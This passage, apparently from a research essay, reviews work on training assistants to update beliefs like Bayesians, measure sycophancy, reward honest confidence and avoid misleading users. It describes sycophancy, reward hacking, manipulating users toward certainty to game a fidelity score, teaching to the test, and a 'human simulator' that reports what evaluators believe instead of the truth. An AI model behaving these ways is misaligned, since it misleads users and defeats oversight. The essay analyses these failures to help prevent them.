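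The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. After each round, it raises the probability of those that fit the user's choice. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. The best untrained language model reached 58% after five rounds, and several were still below 40%. People who took the assistant's role for 48 of the users improved from 39% to 47%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

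The researchers then trained three models in two ways. In *oracle teaching*, a model imitated an assistant that always chose the right flight. In *Bayesian teaching*, it imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
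| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even when wrong, teach better than an oracle's right answers because they show what the evidence supports so far. In the first rounds, nobody could work out the right flight from the evidence, so the oracle's answer gives a conclusion without any way of reaching it.

The training also improved accuracy on tasks it didn't cover. Accuracy rose from 36–41% to 59–66% on a similar task with hotels, and from 43–59% to 69–73% in a simulated shop with real products. Training directly on the shopping task raised accuracy there even more.

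The results were weaker with 500 real people. Participants' choices did not always match their stated preferences, which limited how predictable those choices were. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people like cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. The models trained with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they handled inconsistent choices better than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

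To adapt the method to beliefs, developers could replace the 624 sets of preferences with a list of belief networks, such as those of Ana, Ben and Caro, and have the teacher predict each user's next credence. Writing that list would be much harder for beliefs about health or politics than for preferences about four features of a flight. Developers would also have to decide how the simulated users update their beliefs. If those users all follow Bayes' rule, the assistant will learn to expect real people to follow it too, but real people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

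A smaller result from the same work supports keeping an explicit record. Qiu and colleagues asked a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then gave the ratings to a separate program. The program generally chose better flights than the model did when asked to choose directly.

### Making a model's own updates consistent

An assistant that tells Ana how much her evidence is worth should itself update its beliefs sensibly. This is hard to check, because a model that moves towards a user's opinion may be flattering the user or correctly treating the opinion as evidence.

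In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by asking a model for the same probability under three conditions. The prompt contains no opinion, a named stranger's opinion, or the user's opinion. A stranger's bare opinion and the user's carry about the same information, so any extra movement towards the user is probably sycophancy. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.50 when a stranger predicts it and 0.60 when the user does. The extra movement, measured in log odds, is ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.50/0.50), or about 0.41.

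The researchers tried this on forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures. All six models they report moved further for the user than for the stranger. The extra movement ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. These amounts would move a probability of 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively.

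A second measure checks whether a model's answer follows from its own assumptions. The researchers ask the model for its prior probability that a claim is true, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. They then apply Bayes' rule and compare the result with the posterior the model gives. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the measure works even for moral questions.

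But this measure can hide sycophancy. If a model had updated too little, the user's opinion usually pushed it closer to the Bayesian answer, so sycophancy made it more consistent. This is a good reason to use both measures.

Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest model in two ways. For BayesSFT, they took the 600 answers that came closest to Bayes' rule when the prompt contained no opinion, and trained the model to give the same answers when the user's opinion was added. The second method adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer was the one closer to Bayes' rule, so no human rater was involved. Both methods significantly reduced the model's departures from Bayes' rule. The extra movement towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with the DPO version.

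Those numbers make the training look more successful than it was. After BayesSFT, the model moved 0.66 towards a *stranger's* opinion, whereas before it had barely moved. Its total movement towards a user who stated an opinion therefore fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers instead asked each question five times, the total rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The training seems to have taught the model to treat users like strangers more than to resist opinions.

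Consistency is also a weak standard by itself. A model that starts with a credence of 0.99 in the supplement and updates perfectly will receive no penalty but still be wrong after several good trials. It could even choose its likelihoods to fit a predetermined conclusion. Asking for the likelihoods in a separate conversation, before the model has stated a conclusion, would make this harder.

### Can the starting belief predict the change?

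Another test needs only the beliefs before and after. As Dorst's argument requires, a Bayesian cannot expect to move in a known direction, so nobody should be able to predict the change in a belief from the starting belief alone. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a measurement, named after the mathematical term for a quantity with no expected drift. The method fits a straight line through many pairs of beliefs:

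change in belief = *a* + *m* × starting belief

If *m* is positive, the model tends to become more confident in what it already believed. A model whose probability rises from 0.8 to 0.86 on one claim and falls from 0.2 to 0.14 on another has an *m* of 0.12/0.6, or 0.2. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a preliminary study of how to measure and train truth-seeking, reports that models with more of this bias do worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

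A model that never changes its mind passes this test, because its *m* is exactly zero. A model that starts out too cautious can look biased even when it is learning well. Suppose 80% of the claims it rates at 0.6 are true, but only 20% of those it rates at 0.4. Good evidence will on average raise its credence in the first group and lower it in the second, so *m* will be positive even though every update was reasonable. Developers should therefore check calibration before relying heavily on *m*, for example by testing whether claims with a credence of 0.6 are true about 60% of the time.

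Developers could also fit the same line to users' credences before and after a conversation. A positive slope would suggest that the assistant entrenches whatever users already believed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together, which is the reverse pattern.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Truth-accuracy needs outcomes, and the most successful training of this kind scores a model on its own answers. Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier penalty for the confidence *q* that the model states:

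reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *q* = *p*, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, but it fails here. The expected reward would be *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*):

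| Chance the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of −0.19 by giving it. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier penalty removes this incentive because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer. Other bounded scores can also work if developers give enough weight to correctness.

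The earlier case for the logarithmic score when an assistant informs a user still holds. The failure arises because the model chooses which answer to have scored, which it cannot do if developers fix the claims in advance.

The Brier version worked well on questions like those used in training. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering questions that require several pieces of information, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the Brier penalty. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the Brier-trained model still had a gap of 0.21, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

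Gains also transferred poorly in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*. The study identified seven ways to fail at truth-seeking, including confirmation bias, inconsistent beliefs, vagueness and excessive fear of giving offence, and trained models to do better on several of them. Training with a Brier reward improved forecasts of real events and made models somewhat more willing to follow the evidence on sensitive questions. But when the researchers trained models on one measure and tested them on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time, and training on other measures never improved forecasting accuracy. Across system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing papers.

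So a developer who trains an assistant to be well calibrated about trivia should not assume it will judge Ana's evidence well, let alone that Ana will end up with better beliefs.

### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

An assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false, so some researchers score the listener's beliefs and not the speaker's sentences. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, define *belief misalignment* as:

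(distance of the listener's beliefs from the truth after the conversation − distance before) / number of things the speaker said

Suppose a seller tells Ana two true stories about happy customers, and her credence that a supplement works rises from 0.43 to 0.69. If the supplement does nothing, the score is (0.69 − 0.43)/2 = 0.13, even though a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either story. Researchers have paired such measurements with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, aiming to reduce deception.

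This is the truth-accuracy objective with the sign reversed. It shows how much that objective depends on fidelity, because a language model estimates what the listener believes. If the model wrongly estimates that Ana discounts the seller's stories, it will record no harm.

The choice of distance measure also matters. The formula adds up absolute differences, which is fine when the truth is known. As a training reward for an assistant that is itself unsure, it would encourage exaggeration, as Goldman's score does. An assistant with a credence of 0.3 in a claim would maximise its expected reward by making the listener certain that the claim is false.

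Kanwal and Tran would use accuracy as a limit on what an assistant may do, whatever else it is trying to achieve. Their *epistemic integrity* constraint applies to factual beliefs that influence a person's preferences:

expected error after the next step ≤ error now, for each such belief

Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier finding that inaccurate folk theories shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting these theories changes the preferences. The limit applies to each belief separately, so an assistant could not make one belief less accurate to improve ten others. The limit does not apply to moral disagreements.

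They have not trained or tested a system with this constraint, and the constraint doesn't specify whose expectations count. If the assistant's expectations count, the choice of score can determine whether a suggestion is allowed. In the earlier example of a user who might ask a friend about the supplement, the constraint would forbid the assistant from suggesting it under the Brier score but allow it under the logarithmic score. An assistant that never says anything useful would also satisfy the constraint, so the assistant needs another goal as well.

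### Training models to notice misunderstandings

Two people can agree in words while meaning different things. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *epistemic friction* for the resistance people meet when new information does not fit their beliefs. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) turns a related idea into a training signal for models that must decide when to interrupt.

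Their data come from recorded conversations in which one person guides another across a map. The maps differ. If the guide's map shows two landmarks with the same name and the follower's shows only one, the follower may head for the wrong landmark while both believe that all is well. For each landmark someone mentions, the researchers record four things:

- which landmark the speaker means
- which one the listener thinks of
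- which one the speaker thinks the listener has in mind
- which one the listener thinks the speaker means

A formula combines these with signs of hesitation or contradiction into a friction score, which is higher when a hidden misunderstanding is more likely to cause trouble. Without the beliefs about each other's beliefs, the system detected only 26% of misunderstandings, down from 65%.

The researchers then trained a model to decide whether to carry on or step in, for example by asking for clarification. They graded it with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to be high only if the model steps in when it should and not otherwise. Over three training runs, ordinary DPO averaged 0.30. Two methods that directly used the friction score averaged 0.41 and 0.43 and varied much less between runs.

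A fourth method trained the model only to prefer answers with more useful friction. The model intervened in every test case and got the highest F1, 0.60. Intervention was warranted in 120 of the 278 cases, so always intervening was enough to outscore every model that intervened selectively.

The comparison with the untrained model also weakens the case for friction training. The untrained model scored 0.41 when given a short summary of what each participant could be expected to believe, and about 0.50 when the prompt also included five worked examples. Removing the summary lowered the scores of both the trained and untrained models by 0.06 to 0.07. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the beliefs written down rather than from the training.

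The beliefs here are about which landmark someone means, not credences about the world. GPT-5 inferred the beliefs about beliefs, and human judgments matched its inferences in about 80% of the 60 cases checked. But Ana could easily be confused in the same way. She might hear "there's no good evidence that it works" as "nobody has looked into it yet".

### Stopping spirals by stopping learning

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, tried to interrupt the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues had simulated. Their simulated user suspects that a neighbour is a spy and talks for 50 turns to a chatbot that flatters 90% of the time. Without intervention, the user's credence passed 0.9 in 53.6% of conversations.

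The researchers compared three ways of adding friction:

| Intervention | How it works | Spirals | Average final credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.6% | 0.54 |
| Reactive auditor | Pulls the user's credence towards 0.5 when it is rising and their uncertainty is collapsing | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| Belief versioning | Also saves the user's beliefs when they are stable and uncertain, and restores them if the user resists | 9.0% | 0.32 |
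| Predictive controller | Estimates the risk of a spiral at every turn and pulls harder as it rises | 0% | 0.50 |

The predictive controller met its target perfectly by holding users' credence at about 50%, so they neither became deluded nor learned anything. Beaumaster and Schrater call this a trivial solution and propose a *learning preservation criterion*, which an intervention fails if the average final credence lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

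They are right about the controller, but the criterion is crude. The simulation with no intervention ended at 0.54, so it should also fail, but they list it as passing. An excellent assistant would fail too if half the claims it discussed were true and users became certain of the right answer each time, because their average credence would be 0.50. Scoring each user against the truth is a better test, because someone held at 0.5 always has a Brier penalty of 0.25, while someone who learns the answer gets close to 0.

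A more basic problem is that the software in the simulation changes the user's credence directly. With a friction setting of 0.3, a user at 0.9 moves to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, whatever anyone says to them. An assistant cannot reset a real person's beliefs to an earlier state. It can only talk to them, and they may not be persuaded. The friction also applies whether or not the belief is true, so it would hold back a user who was correctly becoming sure of something.

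A further test kept the simulated user but replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, instructed to be highly sycophantic. About 40% of the replies neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed. When the researchers counted these as agreement, spirals fell from 100% to 47% with the reactive auditor and to 16.5% with belief versioning. When they counted them as disagreement, spirals fell from 55.8% to 0% with the reactive auditor and to 37% with belief versioning, reversing the ranking. Without the sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o produced almost no spirals.

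### Making the user easier to predict

The controller that froze its users would also have scored very well on fidelity, because an assistant can predict a user who always says 50%. An assistant could also raise its score by making the user certain. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the user holds one credence and a 40% chance that they hold another, it expects a fidelity reward of about −0.67. If it first talks the user into complete certainty, it can expect a reward of 0. It could also cheat more gently by mentioning its own estimate and letting the user adopt it.

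The best protection is to use separate parts of the assistant to predict users' credences and to talk to users. Developers could train the predictor on recorded conversations that it could not have influenced, and give the part that talks to users no reward for fidelity. They would need to retrain the predictor on new recordings, because people who use a new assistant may come to think differently.

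Kanwal and Tran also suggest limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with a baseline such as a human tutor. A similar limit on credences would prevent an assistant from pushing users towards certainty, but it would also hinder good corrections. For example, the evidence supports moving Ana's credence from 0.69 to 0.02, which is a large shift.

### Teaching to the measured questions

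Training an assistant on truth-accuracy can encourage it to teach to the test. Even if developers fix the scored questions in advance, an assistant that can guess them has a reason to drill the user on those answers and neglect everything else. Ana might learn to say "2%" about this supplement, then believe in the next one because two colleagues vouch for it, even though both read the same newsletter.

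Developers can draw the test questions from a much larger pool after the conversation ends, and include questions on related subjects, as Forethought suggests. They can also ask again a month later. This is expensive because it requires real people.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested an automated substitute for measuring users' beliefs, with disappointing results. It checked whether a model's answer helped a second model predict related facts from web searches. The answers that helped varied with the second model used, and the results did not correlate with people's ratings of the models.

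Even a perfect test of this kind covers only questions whose answers someone can verify. An assistant trained on those questions may become very good at improving users' beliefs about election results and drug trials but learn nothing about how to discuss a user's marriage.

### Reporting what people would believe

The most serious way for the assistant to cheat is to tell people what they would judge to be true instead of what is true. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this in work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI to report what it believes even about things its developers cannot observe. A *human simulator* is an AI that answers as its human evaluators would.

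*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about those three, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on whether the sun was shining. They have to hope that an AI trained on the questions they can check will be honest about the rest.

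This training could produce an AI that reports its own best estimate, or one that predicts what the evaluators would conclude and reports that. As long as the evaluators are right about every question used in training, both AIs give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on questions the evaluators would get wrong. For example, if the wind gauge jams at zero and nobody notices, the first AI may infer from the other measurements that it is windy, while the second will say that the air is still.

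Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct. Such a strategy provides no basis for choosing between an honest AI and a dishonest one that performs equally well. The result also covers systems without goals of their own, such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI.

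The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone. It does not imply that training will usually produce a simulator, or that developers can do nothing about it. They might still examine a model's internal activity, or design the system so that an honest answer is the easier one to learn.

A belief-modelling assistant is especially prone to this problem because fidelity training teaches it to simulate people. The assistant should answer 0.69 when someone asks what Ana believes, but 0.02 when Ana asks whether the supplement works. An assistant that has learned to predict Ana's beliefs well might answer 0.69 to both questions. Storing the two numbers in separate entries lets a reader see which is which, but it does not prove that the second is the model's actual estimate.

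Scoring an AI against outcomes that nobody knew when it made its predictions discourages it from copying its evaluators' beliefs. If evaluators gave a trial an 80% chance of succeeding and it failed, an AI that had copied them loses reward. But a more capable AI would predict what evaluators will conclude *after* the results come in, which matches the truth on every question that someone eventually checks. Its answers could then differ from the truth only on questions that nobody ever checks, but these include many of the questions people would most like an AI's help with.

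### How strongly AI moves beliefs

One well-known experiment suggests that assistants can have a large and lasting effect on what people think, which makes all of this matter more.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This study comes closest to demonstrating the proposal's main hope, since the model used each person's own reasons to weaken a false belief. However, participants typed in those reasons themselves, so the model did not have to infer them.

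A truth-accuracy reward would train this skill further, and the same assistant could then use it to argue for a false claim.
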